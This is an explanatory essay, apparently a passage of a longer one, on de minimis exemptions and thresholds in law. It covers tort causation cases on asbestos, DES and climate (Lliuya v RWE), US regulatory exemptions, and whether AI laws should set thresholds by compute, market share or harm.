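# De minimis exemptions from regulatory duties, and whether AI laws should set them by market share, compute or absolute harm

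## What is a de minimis exemption, and what can its threshold measure?

A de minimis exemption releases a person or firm from a legal duty, in whole or in part, because their contribution to some harm seems too small to matter. Statutes exempt small employers, small polluters and small sales of shares, among others. Legislators writing artificial intelligence (AI) laws have to decide whether to exempt small developers, the companies and research groups that train AI models. If they do, they could measure size by a developer's market share, the amount of computation used to train its model, its revenue, the number of people who use the model, or the damage the model could do. The same developer can count as small on one of these measures and large on another.

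### The maxim

The name comes from the Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means "the law does not concern itself with trifles." The glossary entry *De minimis non curat lex*, from the law-report publisher ICLR, describes a threshold below which the law takes no notice of a matter. Miller (2024), in *De Minimis Non Curat Lex?*, dates the wording to the late Middle Ages, when it was apparently adapted from a saying about the praetor, a Roman magistrate. Miller also thinks the maxim is untrue, because much of the law deals with small matters and the minimum sums that courts set for hearing a claim are sometimes low enough to disprove it.

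An amount that seems trivial to one person can matter a great deal to another. In *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained that lawyers used the de minimis maxim to justify denying equity, a branch of English justice, to anyone with a claim of ten pounds or less. He pointed out that ten pounds could keep a family for half a year.

Lawyers often trace the modern principle to an English case of 1818, *The Reward*. The judge, Sir William Scott, held that a court may overlook a breach which, "if continued in practice, would weigh little or nothing on the public interest". The words "if continued in practice" matter because a breach that is trivial once may be serious when repeated. For example, it isn't worth trying a shopkeeper who once gives a customer a gram too little, but a trial might be worthwhile if all shopkeepers habitually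 gave short weight.

Judges have since used the maxim in two ways, which the Canadian law article *Why De Minimis is a Defence* (2021) distinguishes. In the first, a court interprets the statute as not covering the trivial act, because it presumes that the legislature did not intend absurd results. A Canadian judge reasoned this way about a man whose pockets held so little heroin that the police could find it only by a series of chemical steps. In the second, the statute plainly covers the act (a poke on the chest is an assault), but the court excuses it. The Supreme Court of Canada accepts the first use but has not yet affirmed the second. Its leading decision, from 1995, concerned pollution. Two of the Court's judges have since cited that decision for the rule that broadly worded environmental statutes do not cover trivial impacts, as the Canadian law blog ABlawg (2024) recounts.

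### A finding, an exemption and a lighter tier

In all of these cases a judge decides after the event what was trivial, whereas regulations mostly define it in advance. People use "de minimis" for both, so it helps to distinguish three legal devices.

In a damages claim, a court may find that the defendant's breach of duty contributed too little to the injury to count as a cause. The defendant still had the duty, and the finding settles only that dispute.

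An exemption set in advance removes the duty itself, so nobody has to show that the exempt firm did no harm, and the firm can plan on not having to comply. Bradford (2004) points out in *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, that some exemptions are broad and others free small firms from a single requirement. US employers with fewer than 15 workers are exempt from all the employment rules of the Americans with Disabilities Act. A narrower exemption frees employers with fewer than 20 workers only from the duty to let people stay in a group health plan for a time after they would otherwise lose coverage.

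A lighter tier gives small firms less demanding duties instead of exempting them. The *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1980), as published by the SBA Office of Advocacy, treats the two as separate options. This US statute makes federal agencies study how their proposed rules would affect small businesses, charities and local governments. Agencies must discuss alternatives such as later deadlines, simpler reporting, and standards that specify a result but not the method, and the same list includes full or partial exemption as a separate item. If a regulator wrongly judges a firm harmless, something the firm files under a lighter tier may reveal the mistake, whereas a fully exempt firm files nothing.

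The same statute also uses the phrase "de minimis" to describe a trivial burden that a rule places on small firms, whereas a de minimis exemption concerns the trivial harm that small firms cause to everyone else. People arguing about small business often switch between the two meanings.

### Why spare small actors at all?

Congress gave four reasons in the findings at the head of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, and they are of different kinds.

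One reason to exempt small firms is that they may not have caused the problem that led the government to act. Of the four reasons, only this one matches the maxim, but it is a factual claim and can be false. Kaplow (2019) warns in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may produce a disproportionate share of the harm, because they are unregulated and because the exemption shifts harmful activity to them.

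Another is the fixed cost of compliance. Bradford writes the total cost of obeying a rule as

Total cost = FC + f(size),

where FC is the part that stays the same however large the firm is, and f(size) is the part that grows with it. Suppose a regulator orders makers of basketball shoes to limit how high the shoes let players jump. Every maker has to read the rule and redesign its shoe, whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million, while the cost of extra material rises with each pair. Dividing by size gives the average cost, FC/size + f(size)/size, and the first term shrinks as the firm grows. If the paperwork for some rule costs $50,000, it takes 10% of the revenue of a firm with $500,000 in sales and 0.01% of the revenue of a firm with $500 million.

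Agencies also have limited capacity to enforce rules. An agency that treats every firm alike may use its inspectors poorly, because one visit to a large plant can cover as much pollution as visits to several hundred workshops.

The last reason is to protect new entrants, because compliance costs may keep them out of a market. Chambers and McLaughlin, who are affiliated with the Mercatus Center, found that growth in regulation harms small businesses but has no statistically significant association with the number of large firms in the industry. The idea currently has political backing in the United States. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) reports that a Justice Department task force has asked for comments on rules that keep small firms from competing on equal terms.

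Fixed costs, scarce inspectors and competition would all be reasons to exempt a small firm even if it did as much damage as a large one. Each is a reason to accept some harm in exchange for another benefit, so anyone who defends an exemption on these grounds still has to say how much harm it allows.

### How a threshold sorts, and how it goes wrong

Most exemptions use a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

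Bommasani and colleagues take their everyday example from wage law. The US Fair Labor Standards Act sets rules on the minimum wage, overtime, record-keeping and youth employment (U.S. Department of Labor, *Fact Sheet #14*, 2009). It covers a business as an enterprise if its annual sales reach $500,000, and they say that businesses below this line escape the record-keeping duties. The exemption is narrower than that, because the Act also covers any employee who works in interstate commerce or produces goods for it, whatever the employer's sales (U.S. Department of Labor, *Fact Sheet #27*, 2008).

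Suppose a café with $480,000 in sales underpays its eight staff, while a consultancy with $600,000 in sales pays its two employees very well. The sales test exempts the café and covers the consultancy. Any threshold can exempt harmful businesses and cover harmless ones, and moving it reduces one error while increasing the other. Raising it to $1 million would exempt the consultancy, but also many more underpaying cafés. Lowering it to $250,000 would cover the café, but also many small businesses that treat their workers well.

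To reduce both errors at once, covering harmless cases and missing harmful ones, a legislature needs a measure that follows the harm more closely, such as the number of workers on low pay. Such measures tend to cost more to collect and to be more disputed. Bommasani and colleagues concede that any threshold is a compromise, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold sorts them into two groups, and because regulators end up using what they can measure. The two errors also differ in their consequences. Covering harmless cases wastes money on compliance, while the damage from missing harmful ones depends on what the harm is.

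### What a threshold can count

For AI, Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model itself, and its impact once people use it. Their list does not include market share, but a 1981 survey of US regulation, which Bradford cites, found that it was one of the four most common tests of size, along with employees, revenue and assets. The table adds market share and lists capability, use and harm separately.

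| Measure | Example | When a regulator can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a total | Percentage of a market's sales | Once sales exist, and only with figures for everyone else |
| Input | Computation used to train an AI model | Before training, as an estimate |
| Firm size | US injury-log rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees | At any time |
| Capability or content | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Once the product exists and someone tests it |
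| Use | EU rules for very large online platforms start at 45 million monthly users | After release |
| Harm | US air permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the industry | As a forecast before release, as a record afterwards |

The air permit thresholds are set in tons of pollutant, an output that is much closer to harm than to the price of building the plant. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless classify the permits under cost.

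Share is the only measure in the table that depends on what other people do; the rest are absolute, meaning they measure only the actor's own amount. A factory that emits 1,000 tonnes in a region with a total of 100,000 has a share of 1%. If the region's total doubles while the factory's emissions stay the same, its share falls to 0.5%, and a 1% threshold now exempts it even though the air has got worse.

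Timing also limits which duties a threshold can trigger. A regulator cannot expect a developer to follow rules about training data if the developer finds out that they apply a year after training, when its user numbers come in. Someone other than the developer also has to be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, so many may fail to comply that the rule has little effect.

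### Training compute, models and developers

Training compute is by far the most common measure in AI thresholds to date. It is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit the data. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. AI laws set thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. These figures are totals, not rates per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Training compute excludes the computation later used to run the finished model.

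A compute threshold applies to individual models, while a revenue or head-count threshold applies to the developer. If a company trains twenty models and only one is large enough to exceed a compute threshold, it owes duties for that model alone. A revenue or head-count threshold would cover or exempt all twenty, depending on the company's size. Legislators can also apply both tests in turn, as some recent US laws do.

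Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic developer-level tests, which can exempt influential developers and cover minor ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was a small entity when it built highly influential models, and in 2025 even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by head count. A huge company in another industry would qualify as large even if it were only trying AI out. When one firm modifies a model that another firm trained, either could be considered the developer, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the two might owe different duties.

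They generally advise matching the threshold to the law's purpose. A law meant to shelter start-ups would use firm size, one meant to stop the misuse of a particular capability would use test results, and one meant to address large-scale disruption would use reach.

### Aggregate and catastrophic harm

The two kinds of harm that matter most here are aggregate and catastrophic. Aggregate harm comes from many contributions, each of which may be small. Smog is the usual example, and an AI counterpart would be hundreds of firms' hiring models each unfairly rejecting a few job applicants. Catastrophic harm is very large harm from a single incident. One developer's model could cause or enable it, for instance by helping an attacker shut down a power grid.

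An exemption has a different effect when harm is spread across many firms than when one firm could cause it all. Suppose that 1,000 firms each cause $10,000 of damage a year, for a total of $10 million. Exempting one of them leaves 0.1% of the damage unregulated, and the amount becomes large only if many of the others are exempted too. Now suppose that a single firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $10 billion. Its expected damage, the probability multiplied by the cost, is also $10 million a year. Exempting that firm leaves all of it unregulated, however few employees or customers the firm has.

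The distinction between harm that accumulates and harm from a single catastrophe is not the same as the distinction between accident and deliberate misuse. Thousands of petty frauds committed with the help of many different models are deliberate misuse, for example, but their harm adds up as smog does. Sir William Scott's condition suits cumulative harm because it depends on how much a trifle would matter if it continued in practice. It gives less guidance about a catastrophe, where a single occurrence is enough to cause the harm.

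## When does tort law excuse a small contribution to harm?

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Small firms owe this duty too, so a one-mechanic garage that leaves a wheel loose is liable on the same terms as a national chain.

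Tort law can excuse a firm because the risk it created was small, but not because the firm itself is small. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a cricket club had not been negligent when a ball hit a woman in the road, because balls had been hit out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. But Lord Reid, who had also judged that case, later explained in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967) that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it.

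A defendant that breached its duty may still argue that its part in the harm was too small to count. This argument concerns either causation or the scope of liability, which is the range of harms caused by a defendant that it must pay for. Most de minimis disputes in tort law are about one of these two issues.

### The but-for test

Wrongful conduct ordinarily counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The claimant must show that this is more than 50% likely. The test sets no minimum size for the defendant's contribution. If a driver glances at a phone for half a second and hits a cyclist, the driver caused the collision if they would otherwise have stopped in time.

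When many parties contribute to a harm, the but-for test can leave none of them liable. Suppose that 100 kg of a chemical is enough to kill all the fish in a river, and that twelve factories each dump 10 kg. If any one factory had dumped nothing, the river would still have received 110 kg and the fish would still have died. No single factory is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, even though the twelve caused it together.

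Not knowing who caused the harm can have the same effect. Lord Phillips, then president of the UK Supreme Court, gave an example in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Four employers each wrongfully expose a worker to a quarter of the asbestos that the worker inhales, and the worker falls ill. If each employer is 25% likely to have caused the illness, the worker cannot prove the case against any of them. The employers would escape liability because the evidence cannot show which of them caused the illness, even though a quarter of the exposure is not a small share.

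### How English courts relaxed the test

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), silica dust from two sources had gradually scarred a foundry worker's lungs. His employer had no practical way of removing the dust from a hammer, but it had failed to keep clear the system that extracted dust from a set of grinders. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to his disease.

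Lord Reid used the de minimis maxim to define "material": a contribution to harm is material unless it is too trivial for a court to consider. A claimant therefore doesn't have to show that the defendant's part was large, or even larger than other people's.

*Bonnington* helps a claimant only if the defendant's dust definitely did some of the damage. The claimant in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973) could not show even that. He was a brick-kiln worker who developed dermatitis after cycling home caked in dust because his employer had provided no showers. Washing would have reduced the risk, but the doctors could not say whether it would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords still held the employer liable for materially increasing the risk.

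Lord Salmon, one of the judges, used invented figures to show what would happen if the court insisted on a 50% threshold. If workers with showers had a 52% chance of dermatitis and removing the showers raised it to 90%, the employer would not be liable, because the worker would probably have fallen ill anyway. If the chance with showers were 48%, the employer would be liable even for raising it to only 60%. Lord Phillips later replied that any rule based on the balance of probabilities can produce such capricious results.

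*Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) extended the reasoning of *McGhee* to mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. Several employers had wrongfully exposed each victim to asbestos, and medical experts could not establish whose fibres had started the tumour. The House of Lords held that each employer that had materially increased the risk was liable. Lord Bingham accepted that this could be unjust to an employer that had done no harm, but he thought it much worse to leave the victims with nothing.

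Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within months, Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma through the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the employers. That employer can then try to recover a share from the others.

### An 18% increase in risk

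The question in *Sienkiewicz* was how little exposure would be enough for liability. Enid Costello died of mesothelioma in 2006. From 1966 to 1984 she had worked for a maker of steel drums whose factory released asbestos dust. She spent most of her time in an office, and the trial judge described her exposure there as very light. She also breathed the traces of asbestos present in ordinary air. The judge found that the ordinary air gave her a 24 in a million risk of developing the disease, and that the factory raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%.

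Greif, the company that had taken over the factory's liabilities, argued that her daughter had to prove that the factory had more than doubled the risk. The arithmetic behind this "doubles the risk" test is simple. If RR is the relative risk, the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, then

Probability that the exposure caused the disease = (RR − 1)/RR.

The result passes 50% only when RR is above 2. For Mrs Costello RR was about 1.18, which gives a probability of about 15%.

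The UK Supreme Court refused to apply the test to mesothelioma. Lord Phillips thought the statistics were too weak, because most of the data came from people with heavy exposure at work and nobody knew whether the same pattern held for very light exposure. The timing of exposure might matter as well as the amount. He was willing to allow the test for some other diseases if the evidence was sound.

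As a fallback, Greif argued that an exposure should count as de minimis unless it had at least doubled the background exposure. Lord Phillips answered that, if doubling the risk proves causation, Greif's test would make an exposure material only when it had probably caused the disease. The court had relaxed the causation rule because victims could not prove that. He also doubted that anyone could ever define de minimis by a number, and left the question to the judge in each case. In an earlier case, an employer had conceded that even a week's exposure to asbestos was more than de minimis.

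He said that, as things stood, a court could dismiss an exposure as immaterial only if it was insignificant compared with the victim's exposure from other sources. Like a market share, this standard depends on what others contribute, so the same quantity of dust could be material for an office worker and trivial for someone who had spent twenty years in a shipyard.

The factory's contribution was tiny in absolute terms, at 4.39 extra cases per million people, or about one in 228,000. A regulator deciding in advance whether to exempt such a factory might reasonably have started from that figure. But the woman in this case had already died of the disease, so the court had to consider how much of her risk had come from the factory, and the low odds of anyone getting the disease no longer mattered. A threshold that makes sense for an exemption can therefore be wrong for a damages claim, and vice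 versa.

The Compensation Act makes liability for mesothelioma all or nothing, so the English threshold matters a great deal. An employer whose contribution is de minimis pays nothing, while one just above the threshold can owe the whole sum. Greif was liable in full on a probability of about 15% that it had caused the disease. Where a disease gets worse with each dose, as asbestosis does, courts can make each employer pay only for its part of the damage, so less depends on where the threshold falls. Employers still contest the threshold. In *Bannister v Freemans* (2020), another mesothelioma claim, the parties disputed whether a low exposure had materially increased the risk at all.

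### The American substantial-factor test

Many US courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. They adopted the phrase partly to help claimants whose cases fail the but-for test, as the river case would. Defendants then began to use it to avoid liability, arguing that their contribution was real but insubstantial.

In *Rutherford v Owens-Illinois* (1997), a claim over a shipyard worker's death from lung cancer, the California Supreme Court held that his family did not have to trace the fatal fibres to a particular manufacturer. They had to prove that he was exposed to the defendant's asbestos product and that, in reasonable medical probability, this exposure was a substantial factor contributing to his risk of cancer. The contribution only had to be more than negligible or theoretical. The jury had put Owens-Illinois's share of the fault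 at 1.2%, and the court let the verdict stand. It also warned against using "substantial" to excuse a defendant whose conduct was a but-for cause of the injury.

Rules like this one rely heavily on expert witnesses. In many asbestos trials, the claimant's expert has testified that every exposure above the background level contributed to the disease, so that a few days near one company's product would be enough. Defendants call this "any exposure" testimony and ask judges to exclude it.

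Courts disagree on whether experts may testify that every exposure to asbestos contributed to a plaintiff's disease. Supporters argue that the risk rises with the total dose and that scientists have found no safe level, so every exposure added to the risk. Critics answer that if the dose matters, the expert should estimate it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed with the critics in *Betz v Pneumo Abex* (2012). It found it inconsistent to say both that the disease depends on the dose and that one fibre among millions is a substantial cause. A California appeal court admitted similar testimony in *Davis v Honeywell* (2016) and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

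The critics have the stronger argument on substantiality. The law requires a more than trivial contribution, and evidence that an exposure added something to the dose doesn't establish that. But requiring precise figures would defeat many honest claims, because hardly anyone measured the air in workshops in the 1960s.

Texas has come closest to setting a numerical threshold. In *Bostic v Georgia-Pacific* (2014), its Supreme Court held that a claimant without direct proof of causation must show that the defendant's product more than doubled the risk. Mrs Costello's family would have lost under that rule. The same court had been more tentative in a 1997 pregnancy-drug case, which Lord Phillips discussed in *Sienkiewicz*. It said then that a doubled risk was not a litmus test and that courts had to consider other evidence too.

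### Sections 27 and 36 of the Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements. They do not bind courts, but courts often follow them. The volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm replaced the substantial-factor test with two rules.

Section 27 covers harm that had more causes than were needed to produce it. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have destroyed it, each counts as a cause. The official comments extend this rule to a contribution that was too small to cause the harm alone but completed a combination large enough to do so. In the river example, any ten of the twelve factories would have killed the fish. Each factory belongs to some group of ten, so each is a cause.

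This reasoning also covers very small contributions. Suppose a householder carelessly poured 10 grams of the same chemical down a drain. If we count only 99.99 kg of what the factories dumped, adding the householder's 10 grams also makes 100 kg. On this logic, the householder helped to kill the fish, and so did everyone else in town who did the same.

Under section 27 of the Restatement, a person's negligent conduct can count as a cause of harm when it combines with other causes. If that conduct was only a trivial contribution, section 36 places the harm outside the scope of the person's liability. The Restatement gives no percentage for "trivial".

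The excuse does not extend to but-for causes. If the factories instead dumped 99.995 kg between them, just under the fatal amount, the fish would die only because the householder added 10 grams. Section 36 would then offer the householder no protection, though the householder might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

Under this rule, liability for the same careless act depends on how much other people dumped that day. That may seem unfair, but defenders of the rule can reply that tort law compensates people for the difference that wrongdoing made to them. The householder made no difference to anyone in the first version of the story, but made all the difference in the second. Even then, courts that divide damages by fault can order the householder to pay only a small share.

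Aggregate harm will often resemble the first version and catastrophic harm the second. If a developer negligently released an AI model, and an attacker used it to cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, the release would be a but-for cause. The developer therefore could not rely on section 36, however small its staff or sales, though whether it should be liable for the attacker's deliberate act would be a separate dispute.

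### Market-share liability

American courts have used market share directly in one group of cases, which concerned a synthetic hormone called DES. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from the 1940s to 1971 to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few of the daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

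In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of DES, a drug she alleged had harmed her because her mother took it while pregnant. Each maker would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. The court later confirmed that a maker owes only its own share, so the claimant bears the shares of makers that are not in court.

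Suppose a claimant has suffered $1 million of damage and sues makers with 50%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the market.

| Maker | Market share | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 |
| B | 29.5% | $295,000 |
| C | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| Makers not in court | 20% | Nothing; the claimant goes without $200,000 |

Maker C owes each claimant a small sum, $5,000. If there are 200 such claimants, C's pills probably injured one of them, since 0.5% of 200 is one. C pays $1 million in total, which equals that one victim's damages. Over many cases, then, a small seller pays for roughly the harm it did. If the courts had exempted every maker with less than 1% of the market, nobody would have paid for the injuries those makers caused, and with some 200 companies in the market, the uncompensated harm might have been large.

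*Sindell* requires the claimant to sue makers that together account for a "substantial share" of the market, so that the company that made the pills is probably among them. This condition applies to the defendants as a group, so it doesn't exempt a maker just because its own share is small. A claimant who sued C alone would fail, but C has to pay if A and B are defendants too. The court set no percentage, although in *Murphy v E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) it held that a single defendant with 10% of the market was not enough.

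New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly* (1989). It made each company pay according to the risk it had created for the public at large, measured by its share of the national market. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore had to pay even if it could prove it had not made the pills the claimant's mother took, for example because its own were a different colour. If maker C in the example could prove it had not made the pills, it would owe nothing under *Sindell* but $5,000 under *Hymowitz*.

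Both decisions depend on every pill carrying the same danger, which makes a company's share of sales a fair estimate of its share of the harm. If one maker's pills had been ten times as dangerous as the rest, dividing the damages by sales would have undercharged that maker and overcharged the others. Anyone proposing market share as a test for AI developers would have to show that a developer's share of the market also reflects its share of the danger.

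### RWE's 0.38%

The most thorough recent judgment on small shares comes from Germany. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake swollen by a melting glacier. In 2015, fearing that the lake would burst its banks, he sued the German energy company RWE. He argued that RWE had produced 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions and should therefore pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property. That share came to roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

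A court in Essen dismissed the claim against RWE in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary, the court reasoned that the flood risk would exist even without RWE's emissions, so RWE had not caused it. The court added that no single emitter, even a major one, contributes enough to significantly increase the consequences of climate change.

The appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (OLG Hamm 2025), disagreed on both points. It applied the but-for test to the danger in its specific form. On Lliuya's account, every fraction of a degree melts more ice, so the danger would have been somewhat smaller without RWE's emissions. The court treated that difference as enough to make RWE a cause of the existing danger.

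But if the harm is described this precisely, everyone who has ever driven a car is also a cause of it. German law can exclude such people through a further requirement called adequate causation. Among other things, the defendant must have increased the risk significantly. *Climate Liability after Lliuya v RWE* (Schirmer, 2025) compares this requirement to the English material-contribution test. The German requirement excuses more than section 36 of the Restatement does, because a court can use it to release a defendant whose conduct was a but-for cause.

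RWE argued that its 0.38% share was not significant. OLG Hamm replied that a percentage means little unless compared with the other contributors' percentages. Each of the world's largest emitters had a share below 3.6%, and RWE ranked 23rd of 81, with about a tenth of the largest emitter's share. The judges did not consider RWE's share small even when they counted all carbon dioxide emissions, not just industrial ones, which reduced it to about 0.24%. They also considered the absolute amount, about 166 million tonnes in 2013, and noted that RWE had called itself Europe's largest single emitter.

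The court counted emissions from power stations run by RWE's subsidiaries as RWE's own, because RWE controlled the subsidiaries. Otherwise, a company could make any share of emissions trivial by dividing itself into enough subsidiaries.

RWE also warned that the ruling would let everybody sue everybody. The judges replied that the requirement of significance would exclude claims against individuals, because the average German emits 10.3 tonnes a year, about one 16-millionth of RWE's roughly 164 million. That comparison separates RWE from an individual, but it leaves the threshold somewhere between the two figures, so a cement works or a regional airline could not tell from the judgment whether it was liable.

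In 1987 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a forest owner's claim over damage from air pollution, partly because nobody could trace the damage to particular emitters. OLG Hamm distinguished that case because the two kinds of pollution spread differently. Where acid rain falls depends on the wind, so a given factory may have contributed nothing to the damage in a given forest. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so every emitter contributes and only the size of each contribution is in question.

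Schirmer argues that an emitter should then pay only its own share, as in the DES cases. He prefers to measure RWE's share by warming rather than emissions, because oceans and other sinks absorb part of what emitters release. One study put RWE's share of warming at 0.321%, so it would pay about €41 of the roughly €12,800 Lliuya had spent on strengthening his house. Proportional payment removes much of the unfairness of suing a minor contributor, but it also means that hardly anyone will find it worthwhile to sue one.

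Lliuya still lost, because German law required a serious and imminent threat, and the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. His side argued for multiplying this by two to four to allow for further warming, but the judges said the result would still be under 5% and too low. The court therefore rejected the claim because of the low flood risk, not the size of RWE's contribution to it.

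The court never tested the causal link, as RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) emphasises. It assumed that Lliuya's account of the emissions and the melting was true in order to decide whether he could have a claim at all. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025), a law firm's briefing, classes the passages on liability as obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on them and they bind nobody. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), from the German parliament's research service, agrees that other courts are free to differ, but expects them to have to engage with such a detailed judgment. It also reports that Lliuya's lawyer was considering a new case on behalf of one of his neighbours.

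## How do regulators treat small sources when the harm comes from many?

The judges in Hamm had to assess one company's 0.38%. A regulator that exempts small sources in advance makes that assessment for all of them at once, often before it knows how many there are. Sometimes the legislature has already set a threshold in the statute. If it hasn't, the agency may still want to exempt sources that seem too small to be worth regulating, and US courts have had to decide when it can.

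### When can an agency create its own exemption?

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations, set the main rule in *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1979). The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building a major industrial plant in an area with clean air. The applicant had to show that the plant would not push pollution past a set limit, and had to install the best available controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted plants from both requirements if they would emit less than 50 tons a year with their controls running. Congress had written a much narrower exemption, and the court held that EPA had no general power to widen it.

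Judge Leventhal accepted, however, that most regulatory statutes allow a small implied exemption. Courts should be reluctant to read a statute as demanding "pointless expenditures of effort". Unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency can exempt cases in which regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value", but it has to prove that the gain is trivial.

The power to make de minimis exemptions does not cover a rule that does some good but costs too much. If a filter would remove a few grams of soot a year from a small boiler, EPA could call that trivial. If the filter would remove 40 tons at a cost of $10 million, EPA might reasonably think the money better spent elsewhere, but it could not call 40 tons trivial. It would need authority from the particular statute to weigh costs against benefits.

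The court treated lack of resources as a separate ground for exemption, called administrative necessity. An agency without the staff, time or money to apply a statute to everyone may sometimes limit what it does, but it faces an especially heavy burden if it seeks the exemption before trying to apply the statute. In an earlier case, EPA wanted to exempt whole categories of polluted run-off because it expected millions of permit applications. The D.C. Circuit replied that EPA could issue general permits, each covering many similar sources. A lighter tier of duties would solve the paperwork problem without an exemption.

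The clean-air programme set a maximum increase in pollution for each area. Under EPA's 1974 rules, small new sources needed no permit, but their emissions still counted towards the maximum and could use it up. Suppose an area has room for 100 units of extra pollution and 300 exempt workshops add 0.3 units each. They use 90 units, so a factory that would add 15 can no longer get a permit. The exemption shifts the burden of the workshops' pollution to the factory, whereas without the maximum it would fall on the people breathing the air.

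Other courts have since allowed exemptions of this kind. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), a federal appeal court let EPA exempt trivial sources of fine dust and soot from a clean-air plan for Phoenix, Arizona. The Clean Air Act did not expressly forbid the exemption, and the court let EPA borrow the threshold for it from another permit programme.

### Cancer risks of one in 19 billion

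Congress can also rule out any implied exemption. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a court held that it had done so in the Delaney Clause, a 1960 provision that barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Two cosmetic dyes had caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists estimated that the lifetime risk to people who used the cosmetics was at worst one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA approved both because it considered any lifetime risk below one in a million de minimis.

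The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted an industry estimate that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk if the peanut contains the permitted amount of a cancer-causing mould toxin. Spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington carries the same risk, because cosmic radiation is stronger at Denver's altitude.

The judges still struck down the approvals, "with some reluctance". The neighbouring provision required the FDA to weigh many factors when it judged other dangers, whereas the Delaney Clause required a ban once the FDA found that a colouring caused cancer. A House committee had heard scientists argue that the government should be able to allow minute amounts, and had rejected the idea. The court could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule, because cancer alarmed the public, legislators thought that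 colouring had little value, and Congress could change the law if the science improved.

The ban could even make cosmetics more dangerous. A manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million could switch to a dye that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in ten million. The exemption also didn't save the FDA any work, since the agency had to do a full risk assessment to show that the danger was trivial.

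The FDA's one-in-a-million line is easier to question than its treatment of the two dyes. It limits the risk to each person, but the total harm also depends on how many people are exposed and how many substances are exempt. About 240 million people lived in the United States at the time. If all of them had faced the worst-case risk from Orange No. 17, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01. At a risk of one in a million, it would have been 240, and ten exempt dyes at that level would have meant 2,400. The scientists' assumptions were cautious, so the real numbers would probably have been much lower.

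### Percentages and gallons under Superfund

The US law on cleaning up hazardous waste uses both a share-based and an absolute measure. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, makes the companies responsible for a contaminated site pay for the clean-up. If nobody can divide the damage among them, each may be liable for the full cost. A shop that sent two drums of solvent to a dump could therefore end up in the same lawsuit as a chemical company that sent thousands.

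Congress added section 122(g) in 1986 to get small contributors out of these disputes early. It directs the government to offer a prompt final settlement to a party whose waste was minimal in both amount and toxicity compared with the rest of the waste at the site. Lawyers call this a de minimis settlement, but the party still pays, usually its share of the estimated cost plus a premium in case the clean-up costs more than expected. In return, it gets protection from most further claims over the site.

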